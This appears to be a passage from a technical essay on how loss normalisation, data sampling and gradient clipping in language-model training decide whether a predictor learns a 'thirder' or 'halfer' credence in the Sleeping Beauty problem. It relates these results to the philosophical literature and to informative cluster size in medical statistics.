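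Unsloth also offers a proof that averaging by pieces always gives a higher loss than averaging over the whole batch, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss. Beauty's coin shows that without this assumption, either method can give the higher loss. Suppose a batch has one Heads and one Tails episode, each in its own piece, scored with the Brier score. A forecast of 1/3 has a loss of 0.278 by pieces and 0.222 over the whole batch, which fits Unsloth's claim. A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.260 by pieces and 0.293 over the whole batch, which contradicts it.

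*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in three more training frameworks: verl, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Verl's developers had corrected it in November 2025, but the other two frameworks still had it in spring 2026. The error also arises when several processors each average their own share of a batch. Eight episodes would then give a credence of 5/12 on four processors and 1/2 on eight.

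Limozin and colleagues measured how the error affected a 7-billion-parameter model's scores, mostly on mathematics tests. Correcting it raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.1, or from 53.4 to 54.0 once they had also fixed a more serious, unrelated bug. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the effect on ability is small at best. We can't infer the size of the effect on a credence from these scores, because a model could move from 5/12 to 1/2 on a question like Beauty's without its mathematics scores changing.

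### Which divisor the correction restores

The usual correction divides each piece's summed loss by the count for the whole batch. In an example from NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, one piece has 10 tokens and another has 6, so the program divides both sums by 16. This restores the batch average, not the sum, however the program splits the batch. A predictor trained on batches of eight episodes now tends to 0.353, and one trained on batches of two still tends to 5/12.

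To remove the effect of batch size as well, the divisor must not depend on how the coins landed. The simplest way to do this is to sum the losses, as *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, describes. The models' developers noticed that models trained with their own software performed worse than models trained elsewhere, and traced most of the gap to averaging by pieces. When they switched to summing, they had to adjust the step size, because a sum is much larger than a mean. With Beauty's coin, summing gives 1/3 for every batch size.

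*Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) divides the summed loss by the expected number of tokens instead of the actual number, which keeps the result on the scale of a mean. For n of Beauty's episodes, the expected number of awakenings is 1.5n. Dividing by this constant doesn't change which credence minimizes the summed loss, so the best credence is again 1/3.

Initial training of language models often avoids the problem by accident. Developers pack texts into pieces with the same number of tokens, and Limozin and colleagues explain that averaging the pieces' mean losses then gives the same result as averaging over all the tokens. If a program cut a long stream of Beauty's awakenings into pieces of equal size, ignoring where episodes begin and end, every divisor would be the same and the best credence would be 1/3. The problem appears in later training on questions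 and answers, where lengths vary.

Some developers deliberately weight texts equally. *SPECTRUM* (2026) describes this as an explicit choice. Its training run processes one record at a time and averages the loss over that record's tokens, so a long record counts as much as a short one. If each record contained one episode, this setup would produce a halfer.

Current software leaves much of the choice of divisor to the user. In Hugging Face's library, a custom loss function can take the number of predictions in the whole batch as an input and divide by it. Otherwise the library divides by the number of pieces, so a function that returns each piece's mean reproduces the old error. The training service Fireworks AI lets users divide the accumulated update by the number of tokens, divide it by the number of sequences, or leave it undivided. Suppose each of Beauty's episodes is one sequence with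 one scored token per awakening, and the user's loss function sums the token losses. Dividing by the number of tokens then gives the batch average. Dividing by the number of sequences gives 1/3, because the number of episodes is fixed, even though Fireworks AI calls that setting a "per-sequence mean", which sounds like the halfer's method.

Length also affects reinforcement learning, where developers normalise for it in several competing ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that accumulating gradients over pieces of a batch can reverse the balance between short and long answers too.

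### Drawing awakenings or drawing episodes

So far, each episode's awakenings have stayed together in one batch or one piece. Many training programs instead store every prediction as a separate example and shuffle the examples. Take 100 episodes, half of them Heads, which give 50 Heads and 100 Tails awakenings. A batch of m examples drawn from this pool always has m awakenings, and on average a third of them are Heads. The batch mean therefore gives a best credence of 1/3 for every m, including m = 1.

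Now suppose the program draws an episode at random and then one awakening from that episode. Half of the examples it trains on are Heads awakenings, so the best credence is 1/2. Summing the losses does not change this, since each draw produces only one loss. Each Tails awakening is half as likely to be drawn as a Heads awakening, which has the same effect as halving its weight.

Two developers could therefore use the same data, scoring rule and line of code for the mean, yet end up with one thirder and one halfer. The only difference would be how their data loaders pick the next example.

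Some schemes give intermediate answers. Developers might limit how many examples they take from each episode so that long episodes do not dominate. If Tails leads to 100 awakenings and the program keeps ten at random, the summed answer is 1/11 instead of 1/101, and if it keeps only one, the answer is 1/2.

One condition for the comparison with Beauty is that no gradient step occurs between the two predictions in an episode. Shuffling complicates this condition. When examples are separate, a step often does occur between the two predictions. If the program processed the awakenings in their original order with a large step size, the Monday update would act as a memory. Under the Brier score with a step size of 0.1, a predictor that answers 1/3 on a Tails Monday moves to 0.267 before it answers on Tuesday, so its Tuesday answer already reflects the coin. With shuffled examples and small steps,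 thousands of other updates usually separate the two awakenings, and the later prediction retains hardly any trace of the coin.

### Clipped updates

All these results assume that the program applies each update in full. In practice, many programs limit the size of updates to keep training stable when an occasional example would cause a very large change. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) defines this limit in terms of the gradient, the list of slopes that determines the update. If the gradient is longer than a threshold c, the program shrinks it to length c without changing its direction. Otherwise, the program leaves it unchanged.

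Clipping can change where training settles. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example in which one data point pulls a number x towards −3 and another pulls it towards 3, each with a force equal to its distance from x. The best value is 0. With a clipping threshold of 1, however, both pulls have size 1 whenever x is between −2 and 2, so they cancel on average and training favours no value in that range over another.

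The following application to Beauty's coin is an original calculation. Suppose that the program uses log loss, updates after every episode and sums the losses within it. A Heads episode then pushes z, the network's log-odds for Heads, up by 1 − p, and a Tails episode pushes it down by 2p. If the program clips each push at c, the expected push is

0.5·min(1 − p, c) − 0.5·min(2p, c).

When both pushes are at least c, clipping makes them the same size and they cancel. This happens when 1 − p ≥ c and 2p ≥ c, so for every p from c/2 to 1 − c. If c is below 2/3, this range contains more than one credence, and each is stationary in expectation. At c = 0.5, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.5 and contains both the thirder's answer and the halfer's. At p = 0.4, for instance, the unclipped pushes are 0.6 up and 0.8 down, which would lower p, but clipping reduces both to 0.5.

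A network that starts outside the range drifts to its edge, and a network inside the range moves at random. With a step size of 0.01, each episode moves z up or down by 0.005, and the range from 0.25 to 0.5 is about 1.1 wide in log-odds. Crossing it would take about 220 steps in one direction, but a random walk takes on the order of 220², or about 48,000, episodes. A network that starts at 1/2 could therefore stay near the halfer's answer for a long time even though the program sums its losses. If c is 2/3 or more, the only stationary point is 1/3.

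Clipping each awakening separately has a different effect, because it can make training settle on an answer that is neither 1/3 nor 1/2. Heads awakenings make up a third of the total and push z up by 1 − p, while Tails awakenings push it down by p. At c = 0.5, the pushes balance only at p = 1/4, where each Heads awakening pushes up by 0.5 after clipping and Tails awakenings, which are twice as common, each push down by 0.25. In a similar example from Chen and colleagues, two data points are at −3 and one is at 9. The best value is 1, but clipped updates move away from it.

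Real networks are less exposed to this than a one-parameter example. Programs often clip the update for a whole batch, and in a large batch most of the conflicting pushes cancel before clipping. Koloskova and colleagues prove that when every update uses the full dataset, clipping changes the speed of training but not where it can converge. With random batches, they show that some bias can remain however small the steps are. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) finds that clipped updates still point downhill on average if the threshold is large enough compared with the random variation in the gradients. The bias is harder to avoid in training methods that protect the privacy of individual records. These methods clip each example's gradient before combining the gradients, so a larger batch does not help. But Chen and colleagues found that gradients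 on two real datasets were roughly symmetric, which keeps the bias small.

Setting the threshold automatically does not solve the problem. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) studies a method that clips gradients at a chosen quantile of their sizes, and shows by example that it can settle away from the minimum, even when the quantile is the median. Beauty's coin is an extreme case. Heads and Tails episodes are equally common, so a median threshold can equal the smaller of the two pushes. Both pushes then have the same size at every p, and every credence between 0 and 1 is stationary.

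*U-Clip* (Elesedy and Hutter, 2023) proposes saving the part of each gradient that clipping removes and adding it to the next gradient. Take c = 0.5 and a network that answers 1/2. A Tails episode produces a downward push of 1 on z, and the program applies 0.5 of it and saves the other 0.5. If a Heads episode follows, its upward push of 0.5 cancels the saved amount, and z does not move. Over the two episodes, z falls by 0.5 units, the same as without clipping, so the network moves towards 1/3 again.

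## Episodes that also contain steps the model can tell apart

Most of the calculations so far, like those in *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, assume that Beauty cannot tell any of her awakenings apart. Real training episodes usually contain other predictions. A transcript may open with instructions and close with a summary, and the input at those points identifies the network's position in the episode. We call such a step recognisable, and we call an awakening ambiguous if its input could come from more than one place.

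Let a Heads episode have j recognisable steps besides its one ambiguous awakening, and let a Tails episode have k besides its two. A network with enough parameters can answer separately at each recognisable step, so the losses there do not pull on p, its credence in Heads at the ambiguous awakenings. But the recognisable steps still make the episode longer. If the program divides each episode's total loss by its full length, the part of the expected loss that depends on p is

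0.5·s(p,1)/(1 + j) + 0.5·2s(p,0)/(2 + k).

The best credence in Heads is the first coefficient divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to

(2 + k) / [(2 + k) + 2(1 + j)].

With no recognisable steps this is 2/4, the halfer's answer. Extra steps on Heads give the Heads penalty less weight in the average and lower p, while extra steps on Tails raise it. The answer stays at 1/2 only if k = 2j, so that Tails episodes have twice as many recognisable steps as Heads episodes, as well as twice as many awakenings. It is 1/3 if j = k + 1, because all episodes then have the same length and dividing by that length only rescales the sum.

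Often the extra steps are the same however the coin lands. The table shows what happens when every episode has the same number of extra steps.

| Recognisable steps in every episode | Best credence in Heads, averaging over the full episode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3/7, or 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.353 |
| 100 | 0.336 |

Averaging within episodes is therefore not enough to produce a halfer. If the program scores 100 tokens of shared instructions in each episode, the trained model is almost indistinguishable from a thirder. The record-by-record averaging that SPECTRUM describes would give a credence of 1/2 only if the records contained no other scored tokens, or contained them in a ratio of one to two.

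A footnote in Dorr's *A challenge for halfers* describes the same pattern without any scoring rule. Dorr holds that 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected amount of conscious, rational life in the universe does not depend on the coin. One more awakening normally makes a negligible difference to that amount. But if Beauty were the only rational being in the universe, and her conscious life would be twice as long on Tails, Dorr thinks her credence in Heads should be 1/2. In the formula, everyone else's lives correspond to a large number of recognisable steps shared by both outcomes.

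Summing avoids the problem because there is no divisor, so the recognisable steps cannot change the weights at the ambiguous awakenings, and the best credence is 1/3 for every j and k. Batch-averaged loss gives results between those of summing and averaging per episode. With one recognisable step in every episode, the best credence is 3/7 for batches of one episode and 27/71, or 0.380, for batches of two, and it approaches 1/3 as batches grow.

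### Three versions of the experiment

Ackermans uses this sensitivity to episode length against Schwarz's argument for halfing. In Schwarz's measure, Beauty chooses on Sunday how she will update her beliefs, and judges that choice by its average accuracy over the "doxastic successors" of Sunday. These are the later moments at which her credences result from Sunday's choice with no remembered update in between. The moments that count depend on when the researchers erase her memory, and published versions of the problem differ on this.

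In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Monday's memories only if the coin lands Tails. When the experiment ends on Wednesday, Beauty remembers her last awakening and builds on what she believed then, so Wednesday does not count. In Lewis's version, they erase Monday's memories whichever way the coin lands. After Heads, Beauty reaches Wednesday with no memories since Sunday, which adds a recognisable step to the Heads episode, but after Tails she still remembers Tuesday. In Elga's version, they erase her memories after every awakening, so Wednesday counts after both Heads and Tails.

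| Version | Memories erased | j | k | Best credence in Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | After Monday, on Tails only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | After Monday | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every awakening | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |

Ackermans obtains these three values by maximising Schwarz's measure for each version, and the formula above gives the same results. The values are awkward for Schwarz because the versions differ only in what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, and on Monday she knows it is not Wednesday. Ackermans adds that none of the writers who made the memory loss conditional on Tails mentioned the difference, presumably because nobody thought it mattered.

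In a more extreme case, Beauty wakes a million times on Tails, but she learns the date at once on every day except Monday and Tuesday. Those two days are just like the original problem. Here j = 0 and k = 999,998, so the formula gives a credence in Heads of 1,000,000/1,000,002, or about 0.999998. Beauty would wake almost certain of Heads because of 999,998 days on which she would know that the coin had landed Tails. Ackermans calls this absurd. Summed loss gives 1/3, as in the original problem.

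A training program has no equivalent of a doxastic successor unless its developer writes one in. It divides the loss by the number of steps it scores. If the developer scores a forecast on Wednesday in every episode, then j = k = 1 in all three versions and they all give 3/7, regardless of any drugs in the story. If the developer leaves Wednesday out of both the loss and the step count, all three give 1/2.

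Schwarz averages accuracy over Beauty's direct successors only, and gives an example of what would go wrong if the average covered her entire future. A coin toss decides whether you die soon after waking tomorrow or live a long life. If you aim for the best average accuracy over all your future beliefs, you should wake up confident that you are about to die, because tomorrow's belief makes up most of the average in a short life and very little of it in a long one. With one scored day on Heads and 10,000 on Tails, your credence in Heads on the first morning would be 10,000/10,001. A program that divides the total loss by the full length of an episode averages over the entire future, so it has this problem.

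### Averaging only over identical inputs

Ackermans proposes a revised rule to repair the measure. The rule groups together the awakenings in an episode that Beauty cannot tell apart, averages the accuracy within each group, and adds the averages. It reflects the idea that a Beauty who has just woken should care about the accuracy of her present credences. She knows it is not Wednesday, so Wednesday's accuracy is irrelevant. She does not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, so on Tails she gives both days equal weight.

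Under this rule, the recognisable steps no longer affect the divisor at the ambiguous awakenings, so the best credence is 1/2 in all three versions and in the case with a million awakenings. To train a network this way, the program would compare the inputs within each episode and divide each loss by the number of times its input occurs in that episode. This gives each loss the weight 1/N_x from the general formula.

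The repair makes the answer depend on details of the input that have nothing to do with the coin. Dorr gives Beauty a skylight, through which she sees the weather as soon as she wakes. The weather has n equally likely states and varies independently from day to day. A given state, say rain, occurs in a Heads episode with probability 1/n. It occurs at least once in a Tails episode with probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)², which is nearly twice as high when n is large. Group averaging counts an episode once if it rains on any awakening, so the best credence in Heads on seeing rain is

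(1/n) / [1/n + 1 − ((n − 1)/n)²] = n/(3n − 1).

This is 1/2 when n = 1, 2/5 when n = 2 and 10/29 (about 0.345) when n = 10. Dorr derives the formula by conditioning on Beauty waking at least once in such weather, which amounts to the same weighting. For every n, summing gives 1/3 and averaging over the two awakenings of a Tails episode gives 1/2.

Dorr thinks the weather obviously should not matter. Realistic awakenings differ in their shadows, traffic noise and hunger, so this rule would give a credence of 1/2 only to a Beauty who was certain that her awakenings would match in every respect. Dorr also imagines Beauty waking in a state of sensory deprivation and opening her eyes a little later. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 until she opens them, yet she knows that it will fall to nearly 1/3 when she does, whatever she sees. In a training set, a timestamp or a random identification number in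 each input would have the same effect as the weather, so a developer who wanted a halfer could get something close to a thirder by adding one.

Conitzer's two-coin example, in which Beauty sees one coin a day and forecasts whether the two match, exposes a weakness in each kind of averaging. If she sees Heads, group averaging counts the episodes Heads–Heads, Heads–Tails and Tails–Heads once each, which reproduces the Halfer Rule's 1/3. Averaging over the full episode gives 1/2. Conitzer reaches the same answer by letting the halfer treat her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings in the actual world. She is certain to draw a Heads awakening if both coins landed Heads, and has an even chance if only one did. Her credence in two Heads is therefore

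(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

But if Beauty instead sleeps through the days whose coin shows Tails, the three probabilities in the denominator become 1/4 each, and her answer drops to 1/3. She could have told the removed awakenings apart from the others, because she would have seen Tails, yet removing them changes what she believes on seeing Heads. Conitzer finds this unappealing but not fatal, and notes that a thirder need not change her answer.

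### When the input shows that it is Monday

Whether the loss is averaged over the whole episode or within groups of identical inputs also determines which kind of halfer the network becomes. In the simplest case, the input shows the day as soon as Beauty wakes, so "Monday" occurs once in every episode and "Tuesday" occurs only on Tails. Summed loss gives the Monday forecast a weight of 1/2 on Heads and 1/2 on Tails, so the best credence in Heads is 1/2. Averaging over the episode halves the Tails weight to 1/4, because a Tails episode has two steps, and the best credence becomes (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Averaging within groups of identical inputs gives 1/2, as summing does, because no input occurs twice in an episode.

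Schwarz derives the 2/3 in two ways. The first starts from a Beauty who has woken with credences of 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2, and who then learns the day. Each of the three situations leads to exactly one later situation, so summing and averaging agree at this stage. Writing V for accuracy, the expected accuracy of her next credences is

1/2·V(Monday, Heads) + 1/4·V(Monday, Tails) + 1/4·V(Tuesday, Tails).

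She must have the same credences in both Monday situations. The Heads situation has twice the weight of the Tails situation, so a credence of 2/3 in Heads scores best on a strictly proper measure.

The second derivation addresses a natural objection, that on Sunday Beauty would rather plan to keep a credence of 1/2 if she could settle everything in advance. Schwarz lets her learn the day immediately on waking and evaluates the plan from Sunday. If the coin lands Tails, the plan produces two later beliefs, one on each day, and averaging gives each a weight of 1/4. This yields the same expression as before, and so the same answer. The derivation extends the average to awakenings with different evidence. Ackermans's revision removes that step, and the Sunday plan then gives 1/2.

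Kierland and Monton also average, but they get a credence of 1/2 once Beauty knows it is Monday. They then score only her Monday opinion, so there is nothing to average, and 1/2 has the lowest expected Brier penalty, 1/4. They call Lewis's 2/3 implausible and conclude that conditionalisation is sometimes inappropriate when self-locating beliefs and information loss are involved. Like Ackermans's revised rule, they average only over the places where Beauty might currently be.

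We can compare credences before and after the network learns the day by giving each awakening two scored steps. The input at the first step is ambiguous, and the network forecasts both the coin and the day. The input at the second step also shows the day. Heads episodes then have two steps and Tails episodes have four, so j = 1 and k = 2, and averaging over the full episode still gives 1/2 at the ambiguous steps. The credences are coherent under conditioning if the network's credence in Heads when the input shows "Monday" equals P(H1)/(P(H1) + P(T1)), calculated from the ambiguous step.

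| How the program combines losses | Credences in H1, T1, T2 on waking | Heads given Monday, by conditioning | Heads when the input shows Monday | Matching position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Thirder |
| Average over the full episode | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Lewisian halfer |
| Average within groups of identical inputs | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Double halfer |

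The first two rows are coherent, but the third is not. Summing and full-episode averaging give every step of an episode the same weight, so T1 has the same weight before and after the news. Group averaging halves T1's weight when its input is identical to Tuesday's, and restores it once the input shows the day. A double halfer accepts this mismatch and denies that conditioning applies here.

The second row no longer matches Lewis if the program adds one forecast of the coin on Sunday. Episodes then have three steps on Heads and five on Tails, and full-episode averaging gives a credence in Heads of 5/11 on waking and 5/8 on Monday. These are still coherent with each other, since the waking credences are 5/11, 3/11 and 3/11. But the forecast on Sunday is also 5/8, for a coin known to be fair. Lewis's Beauty starts from 1/2, and a network trained this way would do so only if the program left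 Sunday's forecast out of the average. Summing and group averaging both give 1/2 on Sunday.

### Scoring two linked credences

Ackermans does not think that the revised rule rescues Lewis's view in the end. The rule itself recommends conditioning whenever each situation has a single successor. Beauty therefore knows on Sunday that she will condition if she later hears that it is Monday. If her goal is accuracy, she should also consider how accurate she will be after conditioning when she chooses her waking credences.

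Let a, b and c be her waking credences in H1, T1 and T2. Conditioning fixes her credence in Heads after the news at q = a/(a + b). Ackermans gives both stages equal weight and uses the Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over the three situations. The expected penalty is

½[(a − 1)² + b² + c²] + ¼[a² + (b − 1)² + c²] + ¼[a² + b² + (c − 1)²] + (1 − q)² + q².

The first three terms are the penalty on waking, which is lowest at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The last two are the penalty on Monday, which is lowest at q = 1/2. No choice of a, b and c minimizes both penalties, because the values that minimize the first make q equal to 2/3. Their sum is lowest at about (0.424, 0.333, 0.244), so Beauty's credence in Heads is about 0.42 when she wakes and rises to about 0.56 when she learns it is Monday.

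This calculation counts Monday twice and Tuesday only once, but Ackermans argues that including a second moment on Tuesday would change nothing. Beauty would work out that it was Tuesday because nobody had told her that it was Monday, so she would be certain of the truth and receive no penalty. The result depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, the same steps give exactly 3/7 on waking and 4/7 on Monday. Under total accuracy, there is no conflict to resolve because the thirder's waking credences already lead to 1/2 on Monday. Ackermans notes that the one-step and two-step calculations then both give thirding.

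The result here depends entirely on the equation q = a/(a + b), which nothing in ordinary training enforces. "Monday" is a different input from the ambiguous one, so a sufficiently flexible network can give any answer to it without changing its answer on waking. The next table compares the expected Brier penalties.

| Waking credences in H1, T1, T2 | Heads on Monday | Penalty on waking | Penalty on Monday | Total |
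|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, by conditioning | 0.625 | 0.556 | 1.181 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, by conditioning | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.167 |
| 0.424, 0.333, 0.244 | 0.56, by conditioning | 0.638 | 0.507 | 1.145 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, learned separately | 0.625 | 0.500 | 1.125 |

Among the coherent options, even the thirder does better than the Lewisian halfer on this measure. The incoherent double halfer does best, and training on group averages would push a flexible network towards the double halfer's answers.

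The same difference appears in Ackermans's dreaming Beauty case. While she dreams, the revised rule gives her a credence of 1/4 in each combination of coin and day, so conditioning on being woken gives her a waking credence of 1/3. Without dreams, the rule gives 1/2. (Ackermans's text prints 1/2 for both cases, but only 1/3 fits the calculation and the conclusion that dreams make a difference.) A network trained on group averages would learn its waking answer from the waking steps alone, so it would answer 1/2 with or without dreams.

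A developer could build the link in, for example by having the program calculate the Monday answer by conditioning the network's joint forecast of coin and day, then score both the forecast and the answer. Training with the Brier score and group averages would then favour 0.42 on waking. A small network whose parameters link the two answers more loosely could settle between 0.42 and 1/2, or elsewhere, depending on the form of the link.

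## Calibration counted by awakening and by episode

The credences that summed and averaged loss favour, 1/3 and 1/2, each match a frequency that an observer could count. The usual test of whether probabilities match frequencies is calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the standard definition for a predictor p that receives an input x and forecasts a yes-or-no outcome y. The predictor is perfectly calibrated under a distribution D if, for every value v that it outputs,

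E[y | p(x) = v] = v,

where the average runs over cases drawn from D. Nobody can apply the definition without first choosing D, which fixes how much each case counts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that calibration depends only on the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. All a tester needs is a list of pairs, each containing a forecast and an outcome. For Beauty's coin, the tester must decide whether a Tails episode adds one pair to the list or two.

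Take 100 episodes, of which 50 are Heads. They contain 50 Heads awakenings and 100 Tails awakenings.

| Unit of counting | Pairs | Heads pairs | Frequency of Heads | Error of a 1/3 forecast | Error of a 1/2 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awakening | 150 | 50 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Episode | 100 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

A constant forecast is calibrated only if it equals the frequency of Heads, which differs between awakenings and episodes, so no constant forecast is calibrated on both counts. Training on batches of two episodes favours a forecast of 5/12, which is off by 1/12 on each count. Varying the answer at random does not help, because Heads is equally likely whichever answer is given.

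More information can remove the conflict. A predictor that sees the coin answers 1 or 0 and is calibrated on both counts. One that sees only the day can answer 1/2 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, which is calibrated by awakening. A Tails episode then contains two different forecasts, so counting by episode requires a rule for weighting them. If each gets half a count, the frequency of Heads on Monday is 2/3, the Lewisian halfer's answer, and the predictor's Monday forecast is 1/6 too low. If each distinct forecast counts once per episode, the frequency is 1/2, the double halfer's answer, and the predictor is calibrated.

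### When the size of a group is related to the outcome

Medical statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as one mother's infants or one hospital's patients. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, apply the term when clusters vary in size and a member's outcome is related to that size, even after allowing for the other variables in the analysis. In one of their examples, researchers expose pregnant animals to a toxic substance and record birth defects. The most susceptible mothers may lose more fetuses and also have defects in a larger share of the surviving pups. Their small litters get little weight when researchers count by pup, but the same weight as any other litter when they count by litter. Beauty's experiment is an extreme case, because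 the number of awakenings in an episode is enough to tell how the coin landed.

The difference between the two counts has a simple formula. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, derive it for the effect of a medical treatment. The average over individuals minus the average over clusters equals the covariance between a cluster's size and its treatment effect, divided by the mean cluster size. The same algebra works for Beauty's coin. With N for the number of awakenings and 1_H for Heads, the covariance is

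E[N·1_H] − E[N]·E[1_H] = 1/2 − (3/2 × 1/2) = −1/4.

Dividing the covariance by the mean number of awakenings, 3/2, gives −1/6, which equals 1/3 − 1/2. If the number of awakenings were unrelated to the coin, the covariance would be zero and the two counts would agree.

Statisticians have two standard methods for making every cluster count equally. In *Within-cluster resampling*, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) proposed drawing one member at random from each cluster, analysing the sample, repeating this many times and averaging the results. With the 100 episodes, every such sample contains 50 Heads and 50 Tails awakenings, so the estimate is always 1/2. A data loader that picks an episode and then one of its awakenings samples the same way during training.

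Williamson, Datta and Satten published a method in 2003 that needs less computing and gives the same answer in large samples. It uses an estimating equation, which sets a sum of errors to zero and solves for the unknown quantity, and it weights each error by 1/N. If q is the unknown frequency of Heads, the equations for the 100 episodes are

- unweighted: 50(1 − q) − 100q = 0, so q = 1/3
- weighted by 1/N: 50(1 − q) − 50q = 0, so q = 1/2.

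When a network trains on these episodes, the gradients of summed log loss cancel if the network's credences are calibrated by awakening, and the gradients of episode-averaged log loss cancel if the credences are calibrated by episode. Seaman and colleagues describe the unweighted estimate for clustered data as applying to all members of all clusters, and the weighted estimate as applying to a typical member of a typical cluster.

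Their review also covers a weighting by Huang and Leroux that divides each observation's weight by the number of observations in its cluster with the same covariate values. Covariates are the recorded characteristics an analysis uses, and they correspond to a network's input, so this is the 1/N_x weight in Ackermans's revised rule, although Huang and Leroux designed it for unmeasured differences between clusters. It requires every cluster to contain every covariate value. Beauty's experiment doesn't meet that condition once her input shows the day, because a Heads episode has no Tuesday awakening.

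Adding the cluster's size to the covariates makes the size uninformative by definition, but it can change the question the analysis answers. Seaman and colleagues give the example of a toxin that makes litters smaller, so the remaining pups have more room and food and grow heavier. Comparing only litters of equal size would miss that effect. In Beauty's case, including the number of awakenings as a covariate would reveal how the coin landed.

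### Infants, mothers and hospitals

Trials that include twins are a close medical parallel, because a mother contributes either one infant or two. In *Analysis of randomised trials including multiple births when birth size is informative*, Yelland, Sullivan and colleagues (2015) reanalysed a trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, for infants born before 33 weeks. Researchers had randomly assigned mothers to a high or standard dose, which the infants received through breast milk. When each infant counted equally, the high dose multiplied the odds of significant mental delay by 0.47 (p = 0.03). When each mother counted equally, so that each twin had a weight of 1/2, the odds ratio was 0.52 (p = 0.06). Only the result counted by infant is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

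It is unclear whether birth size was informative in this trial. The estimated odds ratio was 0.60 for single infants and 0.31 for twins, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. In the simulations by Yelland and colleagues, birth size is informative by design. A treatment raises a developmental score by 4 points in single infants and 2 points in twins, and 20% of mothers have twins. The average effect by mother is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.60. Twins make up a third of the infants, so the average by infant is 3.33.

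Since 2023, trial statisticians have paid more attention to the choice when a trial assigns treatments to whole hospitals or schools. In *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a trial that compared two blood transfusion policies in six hospitals. The estimated difference in self-rated health between the policies was 4.15 points when averaged over patients and 2.84 when averaged over hospitals. The two averages differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. In a simulation where hospital size did not matter, at least five such differences occurred 4.8% of the time. The evidence is suggestive at best, since both intervals for self-rated health include zero and 46% of the data on that outcome were missing. Blette and colleagues later developed formal tests for informative cluster size and found no definitive evidence of it in a trial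 in 31 children's intensive care units.

In *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for cluster randomised trials, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state how they weight individuals and clusters when they define the effect they want to measure. Their example has two clusters of 10 people with a treatment effect of 5 and two clusters of 100 people with an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 by individual and 3 by cluster. The guideline does not rank the two averages. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* found 11 trials that used methods able to target either average, and none of them clearly stated which one it was estimating.

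The purpose of a study often determines how to count. Yelland and colleagues generally recommend counting by infant, because that describes the total burden of disease and the demand for health and education services. *Saturation in G* (2026) suggests that averaging over clusters may suit outcomes that reflect how clusters behave. Blette and colleagues warn against choosing a method based on a test for informative size. In their simulations, this produced biased estimates and too many false positives when the relation between size and effect was mild or moderate.

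### Which question Beauty answers

*The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (2008), by Berry Groisman, also treats the puzzle as two questions. In his analogy, a machine tosses a coin many times and puts one green ball in a box for each Heads and two red balls for each Tails. The probability that a toss adds a green ball is 1/2, and the probability that a ball drawn from the full box is green is 1/3. Both numbers are correct, and neither requires anyone to change her mind about the coin. But Groisman argues that when Beauty is asked on waking, the question is about her present awakening, so she should answer 1/3.

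Thirders defend that reading by pointing out that Beauty asks from within an awakening. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) adds an outsider, Prince Probability, who gives Heads a probability of 1/2 before he opens Beauty's sealed laboratory. Suppose he is equally likely to come on Monday or Tuesday. He finds her awake with probability 1/2 if the coin landed Heads and with probability 1 if it landed Tails, so on finding her awake he lowers his credence in Heads to

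(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Beauty seems to learn nothing about the coin from meeting him, which suggests that she should already have been at 1/3.

Halfers reply that the experiment contains only one coin toss. *Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2014) models it with Heads and Tails as the only outcomes and, like Lewis, concludes that waking gives Beauty no new information about the coin. On this view, the Prince's evidence differs from Beauty's because only he could have found her asleep.

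Calibration cannot decide between a credence of 1/3 in Heads and a credence of 1/2. The long-run argument for 1/3 is based on counting awakenings, but a halfer can count the same repetitions by episode and find Heads in half of the episodes.

The two Tails awakenings share one coin toss, so 150 awakenings carry only as much information as 100 tosses. Treating the awakenings as independent gives the estimate of 1/3 a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 0.038. Accounting for the shared toss raises the standard error to 0.044 but doesn't change the estimate.

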